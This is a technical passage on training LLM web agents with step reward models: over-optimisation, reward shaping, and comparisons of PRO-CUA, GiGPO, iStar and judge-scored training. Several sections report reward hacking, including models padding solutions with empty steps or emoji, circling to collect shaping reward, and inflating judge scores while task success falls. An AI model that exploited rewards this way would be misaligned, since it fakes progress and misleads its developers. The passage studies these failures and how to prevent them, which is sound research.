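The penalty in Choudhury's update applies to single actions, but small changes add up over a run. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of the overrated action rose from 2% to 13% per step. If that action is available at each of 14 steps, the share of runs that contain it at least once rises from 25% to 86%. A stronger penalty would reduce this increase, but would also slow the policy's shift toward actions that really are better.

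The penalty doesn't help when a site is redesigned either, because even an unchanged agent can then encounter pages the reward model wasn't trained on.

#### Retraining on the new policy's runs

This is the reward-model counterpart of DAgger, and every iteration of Choudhury's method includes it. Success levelled off during each iteration, which Choudhury attributes to over-optimisation, and rose again with the retrained model. Success had nearly stopped improving by the third iteration, possibly because the 3B model had reached its limit.

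Retraining the reward model on fresh runs corrects its scores for actions the agent has come to overuse, because the training data now includes cases where those actions fail. However, the developer must pay for new runs each time. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* describes frequent retraining as costly even for reasoning tasks, where no website has to respond. *PRO-CUA* collects new states from the current agent in each of ten rounds, so the agent trains on situations it currently reaches. But it uses a prompted model as its judge and doesn't retrain it on the results, so systematic errors in the judge's scores can persist through all ten rounds.

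#### Labelling states from failed runs

Rollout-based methods such as Choudhury's include failed runs automatically, while demonstration-based methods need extra labels for them. *PRO-CUA* uses states from both successful and failed runs, but only if the agent declared the task finished within the step limit. This excludes many runs in which the agent was stuck on one page, where a reliable judge could be especially useful.

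Recovery labels are also harder to obtain than labels for ordinary steps. If correcting the date succeeds 20% of the time and carrying on succeeds 5% of the time, it takes about 37 rollouts of each action for the difference to reach two standard errors. Every rollout has to start from the same mistake, but *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* points out that live pages can't be copied or reset at will.

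The SurfPRM approach needs no new runs, but few of its examples resemble a lost agent. Only 252 of the 9,821 pairs have a rejected action that repeats an earlier step or returns to an earlier page. These pairs can teach the model not to enter a loop, but their histories still come from successful runs.

#### Abstaining when unsure

A reward model could also output an uncertainty estimate with each score. In the example with eight familiar and eight unfamiliar actions, subtracting one standard deviation of the error from each score reduces how often the agent chooses an unfamiliar action from 52% to about 14%, and raises the true success rate from 0.60 to 0.67. When a score is too uncertain, the agent could take a reversible action, gather more information or ask the user instead of acting on it.

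This requires a reliable estimate of the error, which is hardest to get in the states where it is most needed. Models that share a blind spot can agree on the wrong action, as may have happened in Choudhury's ensemble. A penalty for uncertainty also lowers the scores of good actions that are merely new, such as using an unfamiliar menu on a redesigned site. Abstention can also be frequent. When Lin and colleagues required three judgements of a desktop step to agree, they got a verdict on fewer than half of the steps.

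There is little direct evidence on abstention by step reward models for web agents. A useful test would keep whole websites out of training and include states from failed runs. It would compare the model's error rate on the steps it scores with its error rate on steps where it would have abstained. It would also need to count the tasks the agent fails because it stops or asks for help too often, since a model that abstains at every difficult step can look very accurate on the rest.

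## Training agents on step scores

Using a step reward model to choose among an agent's proposed actions takes extra computation at every step and leaves the agent unchanged. Training on the scores instead updates the policy so that the agent proposes better actions. Whether this works depends on how the training algorithm converts scores into policy updates.

### From a score to an update

A score can serve as a ranking, as in the DPO training that Choudhury and Putta and colleagues used. For one pair of actions, with $a^w$ preferred and $a^l$ rejected, the policy's parameters $\theta$ change by

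$$\Delta\theta \propto \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(a^w \mid h) - \nabla \log \pi(a^l \mid h)\big],$$

where $m = \beta\log\frac{\pi(a^w \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w \mid h)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a^l \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l \mid h)}$ measures how far the policy has already moved in this direction. The scores determine only which action is $a^w$. A lead of 0.01 produces the same update as a lead of 0.5.

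A score can also act as a reward at every step. The algorithm adds the scores $S_k$, with some weight $c$, to the final grade and credits each action with everything that follows it:

$$G_t = r(\tau) + c\sum_{k \ge t} S_k, \qquad \Delta\theta \propto (G_t - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t).$$

Here $b$ is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average total from that point.

Or the reward model simply passes or fails each action. The agent samples $G$ actions after one history, each gets a grade $g_k$ of 1 or 0, and the algorithm compares the grades within the group:

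$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{g_k - \text{mean}(g)}{\text{std}(g)}, \qquad \Delta\theta \propto \sum_{k=1}^{G} \hat{A}_k\,\nabla \log \pi(a_k \mid h).$$

If one action in four passes, it receives +1.73 and the others receive −0.58 each. If three pass, they receive +0.58 each and the one that fails receives −1.73. If all four get the same grade, they each receive 0 and don't change the agent.

When rewards add up over a run, an agent can earn more by taking more steps. Rankings and group grades prevent this because they compare actions at a single point in the task.

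### Why summed values reward delay

Adding up step scores can reward an agent more for idling than for finishing the task, even when every score is accurate. Suppose a step reward model scores each step by the task's chance of eventual success. Ten idle steps that leave this chance at 0.6 add up to 6.0. An agent that finishes in three steps, scored 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, receives 2.4, or 3.4 with a final grade of 1. The idle agent's total is higher because the sum counts the same chance of success again at every step.

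Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, saw this happen in mathematics. They trained a 1.5B model with PPO on success rewards plus the summed scores of a process reward model. It was less accurate than a model trained on success alone. Its solutions grew longer and filled with empty steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one example, the reward model gave each of these steps only 0.12 to 0.20, but there were so many that the total return reached 146.

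Their first remedy, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from every score and sets positive results to zero. With $\eta = 0.8$, the ten idle steps earn −2.0 in total and the three useful ones −0.2. This fixes the example but gives the agent a reason to quit hard tasks. If genuine attempts score 0.3 per step, ten steps earn −5.0, while quitting after one earns −0.5. Developers would have to give these penalties little weight relative to the final grade.

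The second remedy, Delta, rewards each step with its score minus the next step's, and drops the last step's score because the final grade already covers that step. Over a whole run, these rewards add up to the first step's score, so ten idle steps earn 0.6, the same as the three useful ones. Gao and colleagues found that both remedies stabilised training.

Differences can also run the other way, with each step earning its score minus the previous one. The sum then depends only on where the run starts and ends:

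$$(S_2 - S_1) + (S_3 - S_2) + \dots + (S_T - S_{T-1}) = S_T - S_1.$$

Ten idle steps earn 0, and the useful run earns 0.4 however many idle steps the agent inserts.

*Stop Summation* (2025), also about mathematics, replaces the sum with the minimum. In the example, both runs have a lowest score of 0.6, so idling gains nothing, but only the final grade distinguishes them. The paper also describes the opposite exploit, in which the model learned to write almost no steps because one way of computing the baseline penalised solutions with more steps.

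*Cliff* (2026), which locates the first mistake in a solution to a reasoning task, gives two conditions to stop runs from earning more reward by being longer. A correct run must always earn more in total than an incorrect one, and an incorrect run must not earn more by extending its correct part. The raw sum above violates both. *Cliff* treats the second condition as optional because extra correct steps may be real progress.

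### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

By the theorem, a policy is optimal with the extra reward $F$ exactly when it is optimal without it. Conversely, if $F$ does not have this form, then for some transitions and original rewards, training on the modified rewards leads to a policy that is not optimal for the original task. Someone who knows more about the particular environment may be able to use other forms safely.

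The reason is the same cancellation as in the sum of differences. Over a run of $T$ steps,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero once the run has ended, the total shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent did. This holds even if the environment is stochastic and the potential is inaccurate. A bad potential can therefore slow learning, but it can't change which policy is best.

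For a step reward model, the conditions work out as follows:

- The potential may depend on the state but not on the action about to be taken. An agent's full history can serve as the state. It also contains the previous action, so the previous step's score qualifies as a potential.
- The final potential must be zero. Otherwise an agent that starts at 0.6 and ends on a false confirmation page scored 0.95 keeps 0.35 that it has not earned.
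- The discount in $F$ must match the discount in training. Suppose training uses $\gamma = 0.9$ but $F$ is a plain difference. An agent that moves from a page scored 0.5 to one scored 0.9 and back earns $0.4 - 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.04$ per loop.
- Losses must count as fully as gains. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, includes the case of an agent that went round in circles to collect reward.
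- The algorithm has to add up the rewards over the rest of the run. If it credits an action with a single difference, the terms no longer cancel, and the action also receives the luck of the page before it.

If the potential is the true value under the best policy, learning becomes much easier. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, the value function of the modified problem is then zero everywhere. The best action at each point earns 0 on average and every worse action earns less, so the agent can learn from one step at a time. A good step reward model could help in the same way, by penalizing a mistake when it happens rather than at the end of the run.

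#### Shaping with a reference policy

Choudhury used an existing, mediocre agent to steady the scores. This reference policy $\mu$ succeeded in 65% of ALFWorld games. Choudhury estimated its state values from 70,000 of its runs and mixed its advantage into the reward model's training targets:

$$Q(h,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q^{\pi}(h,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma V^{\mu}(h') - V^{\mu}(h)\big].$$

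With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 10,000 runs of the agent, success rose steadily to 82% over about 700 training steps, whereas without the reference it had collapsed to 32%. The reference values came from another 70,000 runs, and the experiment does not show what 80,000 runs of the agent would have achieved.

The bracket has the form of a shaped reward, but the theorem does not cover Choudhury's method, because the policy update ranks actions by the mixed score instead of adding the bracket up over a run. The reference's weaknesses can therefore change which action the agent learns to prefer. In the booking example, requesting the slot is worth 0.66 to the agent and opening the calendar 0.70. A reference that handles calendars badly might value requesting the slot at 0.64 and opening the calendar at 0.50. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the mixed scores are 0.65 and 0.60 (leaving out the shared $V^{\mu}$), so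 the agent wrongly learns to prefer requesting the slot. Any $\alpha$ above 0.22 reverses the order here. A developer could start with a high $\alpha$, while the agent's own scores are noisy, and reduce it later.

### PRO-CUA: grading untried actions

*PRO-CUA*, whose experiments date from May 2026, trains web agents on pass or fail grades within groups. The agents are Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Training alternates between two stages for ten rounds.

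In the first stage, the current agent attempts 256 tasks on live websites, taking at most 20 steps on each. A high sampling temperature makes its runs vary. For each step of every finished run, successful or not, the program stores the instruction, all earlier thoughts and actions, and the latest screenshot.

The second stage doesn't touch the websites. For each stored situation, the agent samples several new thoughts and actions. A vision-language model grades each one, using the instruction, the action history and the screenshot with a red mark where the click would land. Its prompt asks for a prediction of what the action would do and then a verdict of correct or incorrect. The policy update is GRPO, which adds two safeguards to the group comparison:

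$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} \min\!\big(\rho_k \hat{A}_k,\; \text{clip}(\rho_k, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_k\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right].$$

The ratio $\rho_k$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio more than $\epsilon$ away from 1 in one update, and the KL term keeps the policy near a reference policy.

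Two baselines used the same base models and the same cycle of collecting data and training. One trains the agent to imitate its own successful runs. The other also uses step-level GRPO, but rewards an action only if it matches the one recorded in a successful run in type, text and position, so a different click that works just as well earns no reward.

| Agent and training | WebVoyager (%) | Mind2Web-Live (%) | Online-Mind2Web (%) |
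|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 27.5 | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| 4B, imitation of successful runs | 29.7 | 26.4 | 23.7 |
| 4B, matching the recorded action | 34.7 | 27.8 | 29.9 |
| 4B, PRO-CUA | 42.4 | 34.7 | 28.8 |
| 8B, untrained | 25.6 | 20.8 | 12.2 |
| 8B, imitation of successful runs | 31.8 | 23.6 | 26.9 |
| 8B, matching the recorded action | 33.8 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
| 8B, PRO-CUA | 43.2 | 30.6 | 28.2 |

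PRO-CUA improved both agents on all three benchmarks, but it clearly beat the matching rule only on WebVoyager. Its leads there, 7.7 and 9.4 points, would be more than two standard errors if about 400 tasks remained after exclusions. The training tasks were also derived from WebVoyager. The Mind2Web-Live percentages are consistent with a test of 72 tasks, so its leads on that benchmark are five and four tasks, less than one standard error. On Online-Mind2Web, the 4B agent did slightly worse than with the matching rule.

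The evaluation also leaves out many sites where agents would buy or book something. The researchers list 28 live sites that blocked the agent or didn't work, including Expedia, Target and Best Buy.

In an ablation on WebVoyager, the 4B agent trained only on states from successful runs reached 34.7% with the matching rule, 36.6% with grades from Qwen3-VL-4B and 36.8% with grades from GPT-5-mini. The full method reached 42.4%. Better grades on the same states therefore account for about 2 points of the 7.7-point gain. Most of the rest probably comes from the additional states, including those from failed runs, which the matching rule can't use because it has no answer key for them.

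The paper's results suggest that training on a model's grades works better than imitation or exact matching. The paper does not compare PRO-CUA with reinforcement learning from outcome rewards, so it does not show whether step grades work better than outcome rewards.

### Random and systematic grading errors

*PRO-CUA* argues that training tolerates a noisy grader better than Best-of-N does, because training combines verdicts from many situations, while in Best-of-N a single wrong verdict decides what the agent does. This argument holds for only some errors.

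In the earlier example, an agent is unsure whether a site has kept its date filter. It succeeds with probability 0.50 if it reserves at once and 0.84 if it checks the filter first. We assume the agent proposes each action half the time. Best-of-4 picks at random among the proposals that pass, or among all four if none does. The last column assumes the agent has trained enough to settle on whichever action passes more often.

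| Grader | No selection | Best-of-4 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Random errors: passes checking 80% of the time, reserving 30% | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Systematic error: always fails checking, always passes reserving | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

When errors are random, training clearly outperforms best-of-N because it only needs the grades to be right on average. Best-of-N's success rate levels off at 0.75 however many proposals it samples, because a bad action that succeeds by luck gets the same pass-or-fail grade as a good one.

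When the grader has a systematic error, training on its scores does slightly worse than Best-of-4. Replacing the grader fixes a Best-of-N agent immediately, but a trained agent has stopped proposing the check, so a better grader can't select it and the agent needs retraining.

A reward model's error can also be the same each time it scores a given page but differ between pages. Scoring one page repeatedly would not reveal this error. Training can still average it out if the agent treats the pages alike.

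*PRO-CUA* reports similar results with Qwen3-VL-4B and GPT-5-mini as graders, and presents this as evidence of robustness. Qwen3-VL-4B was more lenient, passing more than 70% of actions, while GPT-5-mini passed about 50%. But the group comparison subtracts the average grade, so uniform leniency changes little. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a grader prefers the wrong action, and the paper includes no Best-of-N run to compare with.

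This kind of systematic error is plausible here because the grading prompt rejects actions that waste a step without advancing the task, such as useless scrolling. A grader could easily mistake opening a filter panel for such an action, much as Web-Shepherd underrated a useful scroll. Researchers could test the claim by flipping a known share of grades at random in one experiment and the grades of one type of action in another, then using the same grades for both training and Best-of-N.

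### Learning from final outcomes alone

Outcome-only GRPO runs the same task several times and gives every action in a run the same credit, which is the run's grade relative to the group. An unnecessary click in a successful run therefore gets as much credit as the decisive one. This error averages out over enough runs because the unnecessary click also appears in failed runs. Step-level credit should therefore help most when runs are long or when there are few of them.

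#### Comparing runs that pass through the same state

GiGPO, the state-grouping method from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, obtains step credit without a reward model. The credit for an action combines the run's relative grade with the action's return relative to other visits to the same state:

$$A(a_t) = A^{\text{run}}(\tau) + \omega\, A^{\text{step}}(a_t), \qquad \omega = 1.$$

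The step-level part depends on discounting. In the paper's example from WebShop, an agent opens the wrong item, goes back to the results and opens the right one. Both clicks start from the same page and belong to a successful run, so without a discount they would get equal credit. With a discount of 0.95 per step, a correct click one step before the end gets 0.95, and a wrong click three steps before the end gets 0.86. In another run, the agent clicks "next page" and fails, so that click gets 0.

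| Agent and environment | PPO with a value model (%) | Outcome-only GRPO (%) | GiGPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 54.4 | 72.8 | 86.1 |
| 1.5B, WebShop | 51.5 | 56.8 | 67.4 |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 80.4 | 77.6 | 90.2 |
| 7B, WebShop | 68.7 | 66.1 | 75.2 |

The gains over GRPO range from 9 to 13 points, well above the usual variation between the three training seeds. The extra calculations took 0.54 seconds in an iteration of about 363 seconds, or 0.15%. (The paper reports less than 0.002%, which doesn't fit its own timings.) Removing either part of the credit lowered performance substantially.

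When exact matches are rare, as on a live site with changing pages, GiGPO behaves more like ordinary GRPO. It is still used in simulated environments. *State2State* (2026), for example, uses it to test whether a new kind of preliminary training still helps when the agent already receives step credit.

#### Step credit from probabilities

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, avoid the need for matching states. Their method, iStar, trains a second language model $\pi_\phi$ alongside the agent. The reward for an action compares how likely that model and the previous version of the agent are to choose it:

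$$r_\phi(h_t, a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

The second model learns from pairs of whole runs, one better than the other. Its DPO loss pushes the sum of these rewards above the corresponding sum for the worse run:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\Big(\sum_t r_\phi(h_t^+, a_t^+) - \sum_t r_\phi(h_t^-, a_t^-)\Big)\right].$$

The pairs are not labelled with the step that made the difference, so the model has to infer it from many pairs by raising the probability of actions that are common in good runs and rare in bad ones. iStar then standardises the step rewards across the group of runs and adds them to the run's relative grade, as GiGPO does.

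This reward gives no general bonus for idling. The logarithm, averaged over the actions the old agent would choose, equals minus the KL divergence between the two policies, so it can't be positive. The actions on a page also can't all earn a bonus, because their probabilities must add up to one.

Luck still affects individual pairs. Suppose two runs request the same restaurant slot after the same history, and the site accepts one request and refuses the other. The request appears in both sums and cancels, so all the credit and blame goes to the actions on the next pages. Training then lowers the probability of a sensible reply to the refusal, unless other runs show that reply succeeding.

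| Method (7B agents, three seeds) | WebShop success (%) | VisualSokoban success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only GRPO | 80.1 ± 1.7 | 85.6 ± 2.8 |
| Outcome-only RLOO | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

iStar clearly improved on RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, in both WebShop and VisualSokoban. VisualSokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. iStar's lead over GiGPO is convincing in VisualSokoban, but in WebShop it is within the variation between seeds.

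Liu and colleagues also tested iStar in SOTOPIA, a simulation of social conversations with no objective grade. They report improvements of 14% and 48% in hard scenarios, but the scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16 out of 10, gains of about 2% and 7%.

The form of the reward mattered here too, although the ablations used only one seed. Standardising the step rewards and the final grade separately gave 89.1% success in WebShop, while adding them together before computing credit gave 81.3%. Rewarding single tokens instead of whole steps gave 82.0%, and using outcomes alone gave 76.6%.

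Zhang considers iStar's main advantage to be that it needs no explicit reward model. It still needs the second language model, and Liu and colleagues list the extra memory as a limitation, but iStar reached RLOO's WebShop score in about half as many training steps.

Results from different papers can't be compared directly. Outcome-only GRPO with the same 7B model scored 66.1% on WebShop in the GiGPO experiments and 80.1% in those of Liu and colleagues, who report the best validation result. This 14-point gap is larger than the gain from either paper's own method.

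#### Judge scores on short and long tasks

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested a judge's step scores against outcome-only training in film-trailer editing. The agent, Qwen3.5-9B, uses a command line and media tools for four types of task: choosing shots, ordering them, setting cut points, and finishing the sound and transitions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored every turn three times, and training added the standardised average of these scores to the outcome credit with weight $\lambda$:

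$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\, A_{i,t}^{\text{step}}.$$

The agent trained only on outcomes averaged more than 60 turns on the finishing tasks and scored 0.201 on a scale from 0 to 1. Step scores with a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.5 raised this to 0.239. On the other three task types, which took 30 to 40 turns, the agent did worse with the fixed weight than with outcomes alone.

Early in training, the judge's scores improved tool use and led the agent to look at the footage more often. Later, the agent reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls. The step scores kept rising while task completion and outcome scores fell, another case of over-optimisation. Using three votes per turn did not prevent this, as one would expect if all three shared the same bias.

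Reducing $\lambda$ to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50 kept most of the early benefit. The finishing score rose to 0.293, 45% above training on outcomes alone, and the overall score reached 0.447, compared with 0.413. The shorter tasks improved only slightly. Ordering shots improved by 0.052, while choosing shots and setting cut points did not improve.

The large gain is based on 26 validation tasks from six films. The outcome score for finishing tasks consists entirely of two judge scores from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhao and colleagues deliberately used a different model for the step scores, but both models come from the same family and may share biases. On tasks graded by comparison with the real trailer, where shared biases can't raise the score, the benefit was small or absent.

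Assigning credit even more finely, to individual tokens, did not help. In another version, the agent learned to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy of the original model that had been given extra information. When the extra information was reference answers, the overall score was 0.277, about the same as the untrained agent's 0.284. When it was written suggestions for each turn, the score fell to 0.044.
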